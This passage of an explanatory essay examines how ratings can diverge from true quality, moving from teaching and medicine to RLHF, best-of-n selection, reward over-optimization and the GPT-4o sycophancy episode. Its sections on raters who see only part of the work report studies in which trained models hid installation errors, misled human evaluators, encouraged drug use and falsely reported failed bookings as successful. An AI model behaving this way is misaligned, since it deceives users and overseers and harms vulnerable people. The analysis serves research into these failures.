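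Other experiments also suggest that the inversion depends on the students and the setting. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, found that students felt they had learned more in the active sessions, perhaps because years of study had made them better judges of their own learning. In *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, Allen and Baughman (2016) found that a hands-on workshop was associated with more knowledge and confidence but not with better evaluations, though only 39 students completed their questionnaire. By contrast, *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little group work.

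### Ratings that say little about learning

Across the wider research on teaching, higher ratings seem to be unrelated to how much students learn, rather than a sign that they learned less. The standard study compares average ratings with average exam scores across many sections of one course, where each section has its own instructor but all take the same final exam. In 1981, however, Peter Cohen combined dozens of these studies and found a correlation of 0.43, which supporters of student ratings have cited ever since.

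Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, traced much of that figure to very small studies. One study of five sections had reported a correlation of 0.90, and another of the same size had reported −0.80. With five sections, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, whereas with 30 sections 0.36 is enough. Journals tend to publish significant results, so the small studies they publish tend to show very large correlations. Adjusting Cohen's data for this lowered the estimate to 0.27. When Uttl and colleagues combined all the studies they could find, including newer ones, they found no significant correlation. Promoting teachers based on their ratings is therefore almost the same as choosing at random, if the goal is to reward those whose students learn more.

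The lack of correlation that Uttl and colleagues found does not contradict the Air Force Academy result, because the two analyses measured learning at different times. The studies that Uttl and colleagues combined used the exam at the end of the same course. At the Academy, ratings correlated positively with scores on that exam, and the correlation became negative only in later courses. Few universities assign students to teachers at random and then require them to take the next course, so nobody knows how common this reversal is.

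### Satisfied patients

In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) looked for a similar pattern in medicine, using a national survey that follows Americans for two years. Patients reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their care from 0 to 10. The researchers divided 51,946 adults into four groups by satisfaction and compared their use of care in the following year. They also counted deaths among 36,428 of these adults over an average of 3.9 years. The table compares each group with the least satisfied quarter, adjusted for age, income, insurance, smoking, health and earlier use of care.

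| Measure | Second quarter | Third quarter | Most satisfied quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of an emergency visit | −9% | −15% | −8% |
| Odds of a hospital admission | +7% | +4% | +12% |
| Total spending | +4.5% | +4.2% | +8.8% |
| Spending on prescription drugs | +2.6% | +7.8% | +9.1% |
| Risk of death | +8% | +2% | +26% |

Fenton and colleagues suggest that patients often request tests and drugs of little medical benefit and doctors often agree, which satisfies patients but exposes them to the risks of unnecessary care. Drug spending rises steadily with satisfaction, which fits this account. However, the excess risk of death is almost entirely in the most satisfied quarter of patients, and its confidence interval runs from 5% to 53%.

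The main objection is that seriously ill people depend more on their doctors, may be more grateful to them and are more likely to die. Fenton and colleagues answered that the most satisfied patients reported better health on average. When they left out 5,754 patients in poor health or with several chronic diseases, the excess risk of death grew to 44%. This helps their case but doesn't settle it, because after adjustment, people who called their health poor had 33% higher odds of being in the most satisfied quarter than people who called it excellent. The list of eight chronic diseases also left out cancer, so a patient recently diagnosed with it could have been counted as having no chronic disease, though the general health questions might have captured some of the difference in health.

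The size of the effect is also suspicious. In a commentary quoted in the online discussion *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, the physician Brenda Sirovich pointed out that the 26% excess in deaths was far larger than any of the more immediate effects. The most satisfied quarter had about one more person per 100 admitted to hospital each year, or four over the follow-up period if the gap persisted. About 4% of all patients died, so a 26% excess means roughly one extra death per 100. If the extra admissions caused those deaths, about one in four of those admissions would have had to be fatal. Drugs and outpatient procedures could have caused some of the extra deaths, but illness that the survey missed seems at least as likely to explain them.

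Critics also pointed to studies in which higher satisfaction went with better results, including lower death rates among hospital patients. Those findings don't prove that pleasing patients saves lives either, because a well-run hospital may be both kinder and safer. Fenton and colleagues cite earlier research in which vulnerable older patients' satisfaction was unrelated to the technical quality of their care. The evidence that higher ratings go with worse results is therefore much weaker in medicine than in the physics classes, though there is reasonable evidence that satisfied patients receive more care.

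### Costs now, benefits later

In the clearer cases, the better option asks something of people straight away and they cannot yet see what they get for it. Suppose the better option brings an extra benefit B and an extra immediate cost C, and people can see only a share v of the benefit when they give their rating. They will rate the better option higher only if

v × B > C

If the better option has a benefit worth 10 points but takes extra effort that counts as 4 points against it, it is worth choosing, but people will prefer it only if they can see more than 40% of the benefit. If they also take the effort as a sign of failure, they underestimate the benefit and are less likely to prefer the better option. If the better option takes no extra effort, being unable to see all of its benefit may make people's ratings less informative but does not by itself lead them to rate the worse option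 higher.

People can miss a benefit even when it is immediate. The Harvard students took their test minutes after rating the class, and they had already learned more without knowing it. At the Air Force Academy, students generally couldn't tell how well they had been prepared until they took later courses. A patient whose doctor refuses an unnecessary scan may never find out, because the benefit is a complication that doesn't happen. Fenton and colleagues also mention that doctors have to raise subjects patients may not want to hear about, such as drug use or a failure to take prescribed medicine. Similarly, telling someone they behaved badly towards their family hurts at once, while any reconciliation comes later.

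This account fits Deslauriers and colleagues' experiment best. It fits the Academy results only if the professors who prepared students well also demanded more of them, which is a guess. In medicine, it explains why patients might resent good advice, but it doesn't show that satisfaction increases deaths.

### What institutions use beside ratings

The Air Force Academy had a common exam alongside its student ratings. Calculus professors gave up their own quizzes and assignments and spent time marking together to make the marks comparable. But the exam had the same weakness as the ratings, because students of the professors with the best exam results tended to do worse in later courses. Carrell and West mention a proposal by the economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal to write new questions for each test, so that teachers cannot coach students on old ones. Results in later courses are a better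 check but take longer to get, and most universities would have to restrict students' choice of teachers and courses to interpret them properly.

Deslauriers and colleagues recommend that teachers keep student feedback, but explain the value of effort early and give a test as soon as possible so that students can see what they have learned. This takes some class time, and teachers have to write a good test. The test is more important than the explanation, because a persuasive talk could raise the ratings of a bad teaching method as easily as those of a good one.

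American hospitals are paid partly on their patients' opinions. In the 2014 financial year, a patient survey made up 30% of the performance score in Medicare's programme for rewarding hospitals. Patients are well placed to judge whether a doctor listened or explained things clearly, but less able to judge whether a scan was necessary. Doctors whose pay depends more heavily on satisfaction are more likely to order advanced scans for acute low back pain. Fenton and colleagues want satisfaction scores to be used alongside measures of whether care follows the evidence, and suggest relaxing the incentives tied to those scores. They also cite research showing that doctors can refuse a request and still keep a patient satisfied if they address the worry behind it, though such conversations take longer.

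## What training does with a rating that points the wrong way

Training on ratings selects for answers that people rate highly. If people rate worse answers higher, the damage depends on how closely ratings match quality and how strongly the developer selects for high ratings.

### Picking the best-rated answer

Suppose a model writes n answers to the same request and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating, a method called best-of-n sampling. Let T be an answer's rating and Q its true quality, each measured in standard deviations from the model's average. Suppose also that T and Q are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and average quality changes with the rating along a straight line. If their correlation is r, then

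Q = r × T + e

where e is the part of quality that has nothing to do with the rating, and averages zero.

Choosing by rating favours neither high nor low values of e, so e still averages zero in the chosen answer. The chosen answer's rating is the largest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. If m(n) is the average size of that largest draw, then

expected change in quality = r × m(n)

in standard deviations of quality. The table works this out for r = −0.3.

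| Answers to choose from (n) | Average highest rating, m(n) | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 1.03 | −0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | −0.53 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −0.97 |

Choosing the top-rated answer from a larger set does more harm, though each extra answer adds less harm than the one before, because m(n) grows only about as fast as the square root of 2 ln n. With 16 answers, the chosen one falls on average at about the 30th percentile of what the model wrote. Picking an answer at random would do better on average and require no ratings.

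If the correlation between ratings and quality is −0.3, the answer people rate higher is the worse of the two about 60% of the time. Carrell and West found a similar correlation, −0.31, between students' ratings of calculus professors and results in later courses. An inverted rating does serious harm only where good and bad answers differ a lot. In the case of the calculus professors, hiring the best-rated of 16 would lower teaching quality by about half a standard deviation, but a whole standard deviation of teaching quality raised students' later marks by only 0.05 standard deviations.

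RLHF gives a similar result. Its ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/β), where a small β means a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the score is the rating T, this shifts the whole bell curve of ratings up by 1/β and changes average quality by r/β. With r = −0.3, quality falls by 0.3 standard deviations at β = 1 and by 1.5 at β = 0.2.

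Real ratings need not follow bell curves. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a version that doesn't assume them. Let U be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Best-of-n sampling then changes the average of any bounded trait, such as quality or agreement with the user, by

n × covariance of the trait with U^(n−1)

With n = 16, an answer at the 95th percentile gets a weight of 0.95^15, or about 0.46, while one at the median gets about 0.00003. The result of hard selection therefore depends almost entirely on how ratings relate to quality among the top-rated answers. Ratings that are a good guide to ordinary answers can still do harm if a few flattering answers get the highest ratings.

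### How a useful rating becomes a harmful one

A rating that starts out positively correlated with quality can also turn against it during training. Suppose people's ratings reflect both quality and appeal, where appeal covers everything that pleases a reader without helping them:

rating = 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × appeal

In this invented example, training can improve the model's substance or make it more flattering. Each improvement in substance adds one point of quality, but the first takes one unit of training effort, the second takes two and the third takes four. Each increase in flattery takes one unit. It adds two points of appeal but removes one point of quality, because the model leaves out a correction the user would not have liked.

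The first improvement in substance raises the rating by 0.6 per unit of effort, the second by 0.3, and the third by 0.15. Flattery always raises it by 0.2 per unit. Training that takes the largest gain per unit of effort at each step will therefore improve substance twice and then switch to flattery.

| Version of the model | Quality | Appeal | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 3 | 4.2 |
| After one improvement in substance | 6 | 3 | 4.8 |
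| After two improvements in substance | 7 | 3 | 5.4 |
| After one dose of flattery | 6 | 5 | 5.6 |
| After two doses of flattery | 5 | 7 | 5.8 |
| After three doses of flattery | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |

Over the first three versions, the correlation between rating and quality is +1. From the third version to the last, it is −1, and the last version has the highest rating and the lowest quality. The correlation changes because the model has run out of easy ways to get better. People's tastes stay the same throughout, with more weight on quality than on appeal.

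Making an answer more appealing is probably often easier than making it better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, argues that surface features such as length and deferential formatting are easier to produce than better reasoning, so training shifts towards them. Reward models can also learn to treat appeal as a sign of quality. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes how a reward model that has mostly seen preferred answers agree with the user learns to give higher scores for agreement itself. It then ranks answers wrongly when the better one disagrees.

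Superficial appeal lowers quality only if the two conflict. If flattery in the example didn't lower quality, it would be the easiest way to raise the rating from the start, and quality would stay at 5 while the rating climbed. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports something like this in a model trained on legal reasoning with a reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while a separate measure of true performance stayed near zero. The correlation between the two often dipped slightly below zero, but the researchers don't interpret this as an inversion. Training on that reward wasted effort but didn't make the model's legal answers steadily worse.

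### Reward over-optimization

The rise and fall in the invented example resembles a pattern that researchers call reward over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized outputs to score well on those smaller models. The gold model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

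Gao and colleagues measured the distance d from the starting model as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same statistical measure that RLHF penalises. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

gain = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the last d in the formula becomes log d, which makes the decline more gradual. They settled on the best-of-n formula with data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they went on to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. A penalty on distance worked only like stopping earlier, although they thought this might depend on their settings.

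Ordinary noise doesn't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues showed that if a reward equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, true quality always rises with the reward, only more slowly. This is the r × m(n) result for a positive r. The fall could come from noise with a different distribution, or from a conflict between quality and whatever else raises the reward.

Later work found that over-optimization doesn't always take this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a reward that is always too generous by the same amount. This reward still ranks every answer correctly, so no amount of selection does harm. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that under fairly general conditions, true quality in best-of-n sampling has at most one turning point. It can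 rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. If a developer selects on an inverted rating like the one in the first table, quality falls from the start, so stopping early doesn't help and the best choice is not to select at all.

More data doesn't help either if the ratings point the wrong way. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of whichever is smaller, the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the allowed divergence from the starting model. The part about data fitted well in tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. But those comparisons came from the gold reward model, with or without random noise, so adding more always brought the trained reward model closer to the truth. If they had come from people who prefer flattery, adding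 more would have brought it closer to that preference instead.

### Raters who see only part of the work

People may also rate an answer wrongly because they can't see everything the model did. This matters more when an assistant installs software, searches the web or books a flight, since the user often sees only a summary. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF does in this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assumed that a rater looks at the visible part of each piece of work, forms a belief about what really happened, and tends to prefer the one that seems more valuable given that belief.

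In one example, an assistant has to install two programs, and the second installation may fail. If it does, the assistant can leave the error message in the log or hide it. A rater who finds nothing about the second program in the log can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it.

Suppose a rater values a visible failure at −4, a hidden failure at −5, and no attempt at 0. If the rater believes with probability p that a silent log conceals a failure, the log's expected value is −5p, which is better than −4 whenever p is below 0.8. A rater who is 70% sure that the assistant hid a failure will therefore still prefer the silent log (−3.5) to a visible failure (−4), and training will teach the assistant to hide its errors.

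The general result follows from simple bookkeeping. For any way of behaving,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose RLHF settles on behaviour that looks better to raters than the best behaviour but is actually worse. Raters must then either overestimate it more than they would the best behaviour, or underestimate it less because the assistant has sacrificed some real value to look good. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. For example, an assistant overjustifies if it fills the log with details nobody wants, to prove that it did the job. The researchers' proof assumes unlimited comparisons and raters who always see the same thing when the same thing happens. It doesn't require the model to intend to deceive anyone.

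In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF made people approve a model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were correct barely more often. On questions about long texts, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after training, up from 41.0%. Training the model on a reward modelled on people's ratings had made those ratings a worse measure of quality.

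In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The models learned to encourage drug use in people who wanted encouragement and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When only 2% of the users rewarded such behaviour, a model learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else. Filtering the training data with another AI model helped in some settings but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Real users may be harder to exploit than simulated ones.

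The 2% result shows how an average can hide a group of users who tend to rate worse answers higher. If the correlation between ratings and quality is −0.3 for 2% of users and +0.3 for the rest, the overall correlation is about +0.29, assuming the groups are otherwise alike. A developer who looked only at that figure would see nothing wrong while training made the model worse for the people most likely to be hurt.

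### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into several of these problems in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

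OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account on 2 May added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had combined several changes, including the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, better use of what the model remembered about each user, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

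The model of quality and appeal shows how modest changes could have had such a large effect. In the invented example, the rating gives quality a weight of 0.6, and training improves substance twice before it starts adding flattery. If the weight on quality drops to 0.45 and the weight on appeal rises to 0.55, flattery is the easiest way to raise the rating from the first step, and quality never improves. This makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and published no figures. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the clicks contributed without a version trained on everything except the clicks.

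OpenAI had tested the model before release, and the tests disagreed:

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard evaluations, including tests of behaviour | Generally good, but none used for release decisions measured sycophancy |
| A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried the new model | These users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model | Some said it "felt" slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style |

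OpenAI released the update despite some expert testers' concerns because the users who tried it had responded well. It later described this as "the wrong call". The A/B tests were a poor check on this update because OpenAI judges them partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' choices between two answers, and how much people use the product. If users' clicks favoured flattery in training, they would favour it in the tests too. The testers' judgement didn't depend on those clicks, but their concerns were vague, and OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

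After the episode, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. In its first account, the company had said it would change how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Like any later rating, long-term satisfaction helps only if users have since found out that the advice was bad.

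### Why reversing the rating does not work

Low ratings would fail as a training target, but a developer could use them to make a single choice among answers the model has already written. If ratings have a correlation of −0.3 with quality for those answers, then by the formula r × m(n), keeping the lowest-rated of 16 would gain 0.53 standard deviations of quality.

A negative correlation has a cause, and reversing the rating does not remove it. In the model of quality and appeal, people like quality. Their ratings go wrong only because the more appealing answers are worse in other ways. The reversed rating is

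−0.6 × quality − 0.4 × appeal

which rewards the model for being unhelpful as well as unpleasant. A model can satisfy this by giving wrong answers, rambling or insulting the user, all of which are easier than becoming more accurate. Even without such extremes, reversal picks badly. In the earlier table of warm, neutral and blunt systems, the least trusted of the nine answers comes from the blunt system, which is the best of the three. But it is that system's worst answer, with a quality of 6, when the same system also gave an answer of quality 8.

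A rating can also point the wrong way on some requests and the right way on others. Shapira and colleagues studied factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored all the replies with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the replies that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. Suppose for illustration that the correlation between score and quality is −0.3 on 35% of prompts and +0.3 on the other 65%. Choosing the highest-scored of 16 answers then raises average quality by about 0.16 standard deviations, and reversing the scores lowers it by the same amount.

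Who gives the ratings may also matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions, because they often believe the mistake in the question. If so, thumbs-up clicks from users would favour flattery more than ratings from paid workers who judge other people's conversations would, and a correction developed for one group of raters might not suit another.

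A better repair is to remove the cause by changing the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty when a reply agrees with a user's false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common. To apply it, the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement and has to know which beliefs are false, which ratings can't show.

Ratings alone also can't show whether they tend to rise or fall with quality. If a set of ratings has a correlation of +0.3 with quality, the same ratings would have a correlation of −0.3 if every good answer were equally bad and every bad one equally good. Because the ratings are identical in both cases, collecting more of them can't show the developer which case is real. Lang and colleagues reached a related conclusion about hidden work. If a successful installation leaves the same log whether or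 not the assistant was set to hide errors, raters' choices can't reveal how much they would mind the hiding, even if the developer knows exactly what raters believe when they see the log.

The developer therefore needs a checked set, a small sample of cases whose true quality someone has established independently of users' ratings. Khalaf and colleagues' method for deciding when to stop selecting already requires one, because its input is a set of answers with both a reward score and a true score. The sample has to cover the kinds of requests and users whose ratings the developer plans to use, because checking ratings on trivia provides little evidence about ratings on family quarrels. It also has to include answers from the model as training changes it. In the invented example, someone who checked only the first three versions would have found a perfect positive correlation, just before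 flattery began to earn higher ratings.

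## The case for keeping users' stated preferences and correcting them

The penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose keeps people's ratings and corrects one known fault in them. Developers could correct other faults the same way. The argument for this approach is that users know things about their own requests that nobody else knows. Someone who wants help with a letter to a landlord knows whether they mean to threaten or to placate, and whether the draft sounds like them. The expectant parent in the Christmas quarrel knows whether they care more about being right or about getting on with their brother. A developer that stops using ratings has to guess at these aims and will probably substitute its own.

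Ratings are also plentiful. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) draws on 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. People's judgements do contain information about quality. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people resisted false arguments more often than true ones.

On this view, inversions come from how and when developers ask for feedback. When a person has just read a comforting reply, cannot check it and has only one button to press, their click will reflect the reply's tone and their own relief as well as their judgment of its accuracy. A developer could ask a better question, give the person something to check the answer against, or estimate the effect of tone on the vote and subtract it.

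### Asking about accuracy and liking separately

The simplest correction is to ask users to rate a reply's accuracy separately from how much they liked it. The developer can then train on the accuracy ratings wherever facts matter. This may help because a single overall rating can hide an error. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers and experts compare deliberately flawed answers and found that they were biased in how they judged factual errors.

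A much larger experiment gives a rough estimate of the gain. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about the care of a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some participants saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one, such as advice to water the plant every day or to start on 500 mg of the drug twice a day instead of 100 mg. After viewing the screenshot for at least 30 seconds, they answered several questions on five-point scales. The last column of the table assumes that the ratings follow bell curves.

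| What participants rated | Gap between right and wrong answers, in standard deviations | Chance that a correct answer got the higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the answer | 0.16 | 55% |
| Overall impression of the chatbot | 0.12 | 53% |
| Trust in the chatbot's responses | 0.08 | 52% |

Asking about accuracy instead of trust nearly doubled the gap, so the wording matters. But 55% is still close to chance. Someone who doesn't remember that acceleration is force divided by mass can't report the mistake, however the question is worded.

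None of these wrong answers flattered anyone, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking a separate question can correct ratings that favor the less reliable answer. Cheng and colleagues offer a hint. Their participants thought agreeing and disapproving models were equally objective, so asking about objectivity removed the preference for flattery but did not produce a preference for the better reply.

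### Showing sources and confidence before the rating

Warren and colleagues also tested factuality indicators, which are cues placed beside an answer to help people judge it. Participants saw one of five kinds or none. Three showed high or low confidence through a label, a chat bubble or a percentage (85% or 30%). The other two showed source icons, either alone or with a sentence stating, for example, that plant experts agree.

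The effects were tiny. Trust was lowest with the percentage and highest with the confidence label and the source icons, but the differences were only 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations. In many comparisons, trust was no higher with an indicator than without one.

The researchers attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike. High confidence raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77, which is the same difference that being correct made. They found no significant interaction between the two, so a confident label helped a wrong answer about as much as a right one. The value of such a label therefore depends on how well the developer assigns it. Suppose it marks a share a of correct answers as high confidence and the same share of wrong ones as low confidence. If the two effects simply add up, the label widens the gap in perceived accuracy by

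0.15 × (2a − 1)

A label that is right 75% of the time adds about 0.08 points to the existing gap of 0.15. A perfect label doubles the gap to 0.30, about a third of a standard deviation, and the correct answer would then get the higher rating about 59% of the time. But a developer who had a perfect label would already know which answers were correct and could train on that without user ratings.

People also disagree about what confidence means. In eight interviews before the experiment, some interviewees took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought that a very confident AI had already checked its work, so they wouldn't need to.

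At the end, Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer had been correct. The gap in trust between correct and incorrect answers rose from 0.08 to 1.94 standard deviations, and the differences between indicators disappeared. This agrees with the effect of feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiments, and it favours asking for users' preferences later, once they have seen whether the snake plant survived. The test may have been unfairly hard on the indicators, because participants saw a single static screenshot, could not open the sources and had no decision to make.

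Fuller explanations did better in a small study. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) had 21 crowd workers compare pairs of short answers to 30 questions. The better answer in each pair was generated from relevant retrieved passages, while the weaker one relied on partly relevant passages or on a language model's memory alone. Workers said which answer they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with an explanation attached. Depending on the question, the explanation listed supporting passages, linked each statement to its source or described how much of the topic the answer covered. Every explanation was truthful, so one attached to a weaker answer might state that the text had no traceable origin or name points the answer had missed.

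Workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 judgements without explanations and in 165 with them. In 69 cases a worker switched from the weaker answer to the better one, most often when links connected individual statements to sources (27 cases).

In the remaining 135 judgements (45%), workers still trusted the weaker answer at least as much after reading a plain description of its defects. In their comments, some said they preferred an answer that was clearer or named practical resources. Specific examples also made an answer seem trustworthy, whether or not the examples were accurate. Workers saw no use for sources on questions such as which Marvel film is best, and they relied on their own knowledge when they felt they knew the subject.

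Some of those 135 judgements may not be mistakes, because "better" here mostly means better sourced or broader, and an answer from a model's memory can still be correct. The sample also depends heavily on six people, who completed every set of questions and supplied 180 of the 300 judgements. And people who see a warning before answering the same question again may guess which answer the researchers want.

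### Correcting for length and style

A statistical correction demands nothing extra from raters. The best-known example comes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran the leaderboard, adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γ·z))

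Here s_A and s_B are the models' scores, z records how the two answers differ in style, and γ measures how strongly votes respond to each difference. There are four style features, which are length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For length, the difference is

(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

which is then put on a standard scale. Dividing by the total makes 20 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) count for a lot beside a 20-token answer (0.33) and for almost nothing beside a 500-token one (0.02). The analysts estimate the scores and γ together from all the votes, then rank the models by their scores alone. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the result as the preference people would have if every answer had the same style.

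Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249. The other three coefficients were between 0.019 and 0.031. An answer one standard deviation longer would therefore win 56% of votes against an otherwise equal rival. After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. *RSI Arena* also re-estimated the length coefficient on two new sets of votes and found 0.169 in one, with an interval that includes zero, and 0.394 in the other, so a developer can't simply reuse last year's figure.

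The same method could work in the earlier example of the warm, neutral and blunt systems only if at least some of the systems were warm on some occasions and blunt on others. In that example, each system always has the same manner, so no regression can separate the effect of manner from the effect of other differences between the systems.

LMSYS acknowledged a harder problem, which is that longer answers may win because they are padded or because they are more complete. Suppose 0.10 of the length coefficient reflects completeness that readers were right to value, and 0.15 reflects padding. The correction would remove all 0.25 and rank thorough models too low.

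To test this, Zilinskas and colleagues corrected the French votes for formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, and 36 of 116 models moved ten or more places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, dropped 48 places, and GPT‑5.3 climbed 43. If the correction mostly removed bias, the new ranking should agree better with tests that have right answers. The table shows rank correlations with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many such tests, for the 38 models that appear in both the ranking and the index.

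| Ranking of models | Correlation with the index |
|---|---|
| Raw votes | 0.72 |
| Corrected for formatting | 0.70 |
| Corrected for everything measured | 0.64 |

Both differences could be due to chance, but neither favours the correction. Correcting for formatting alone slightly lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks with enough models to compare. A defender of style control can fairly reply that benchmark scores don't reflect how easy an answer is to read, so they are a poor measure of what users need. But this also counts against style control, because it means some of the style was worth having.

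Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both rankings and running experiments that vary an answer's formatting but not its content. A developer could run such an experiment cheaply before training by having a model write a plain and a decorated version of each answer and asking people to choose between them. The difference in votes would measure the effect of decoration alone.

Their data offer some support for the view that the timing of ratings is to blame. When people voted after a single exchange, one standard deviation more bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 30%, compared with 7% in longer conversations. People may rely less on appearance once they have seen more of what a model can do. But users chose whether to keep talking, so those who did may have differed from the start.

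### Building known biases into the reward model

The corrections so far rank models. To affect training, a correction has to change the score that each answer earns. Ye and colleagues, who described how reward models learn to treat agreement as a sign of quality, also built a model meant to resist this. They first measure a list of suspect features in every answer. Simple rules count its length and the variety of its words, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. They then train the reward model to minimise

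−log σ(score gap − λ₁ × similarity) + λ₂ × (sum of squared correlations)

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula and the score gap is the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one. Similarity is high when the two answers have much the same length, tone and so on. The model then needs a wider gap to reach the same loss, which pushes it to find some other difference between them. The last term penalises any correlation between the scores and the listed features across a batch of answers.

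On RewardBench, a set of comparisons with agreed winners, this reward model scored 87.8% accuracy overall, against 83.6% for a standard one built on the same base model. On a second benchmark, its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, while the standard model's scores correlated substantially with length. But the debiased model picked the better answer in only 46.9% of that benchmark's hardest comparisons, which is no better than guessing, so removing the correlation between reward and a bias doesn't give a model the knowledge it needs to tell good answers from bad.

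The choice of features matters too. GPT-4o rated sycophancy by how far each answer agreed with or flattered the user, so an answer that agreed with a user who was right would also have scored high. The features include helpfulness and creativity, which most developers would want a reward to track.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, used such features for the opposite purpose, giving the reward model four of them as extra inputs: length, toxicity, signs of a refusal and how closely the answer matched the prompt. On a public set of human preferences from Anthropic, this raised the model's score for predicting people's choices from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That score measures how well the model imitates the raters, so if raters favour long answers, a model given the length of each answer will predict that preference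 more accurately, and an assistant trained on its scores will write longer answers. To remove the bias, the developer would have to score the answers as if they were all the same length, as style control does.

### What people say and what they do

If ratings are unreliable, a developer might prefer to track what people do, such as how long they stay and whether they come back. Defenders of stated preferences can reasonably reply that what people do may not show what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the developer to a host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host refills the bowl, assuming the guest wants more, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

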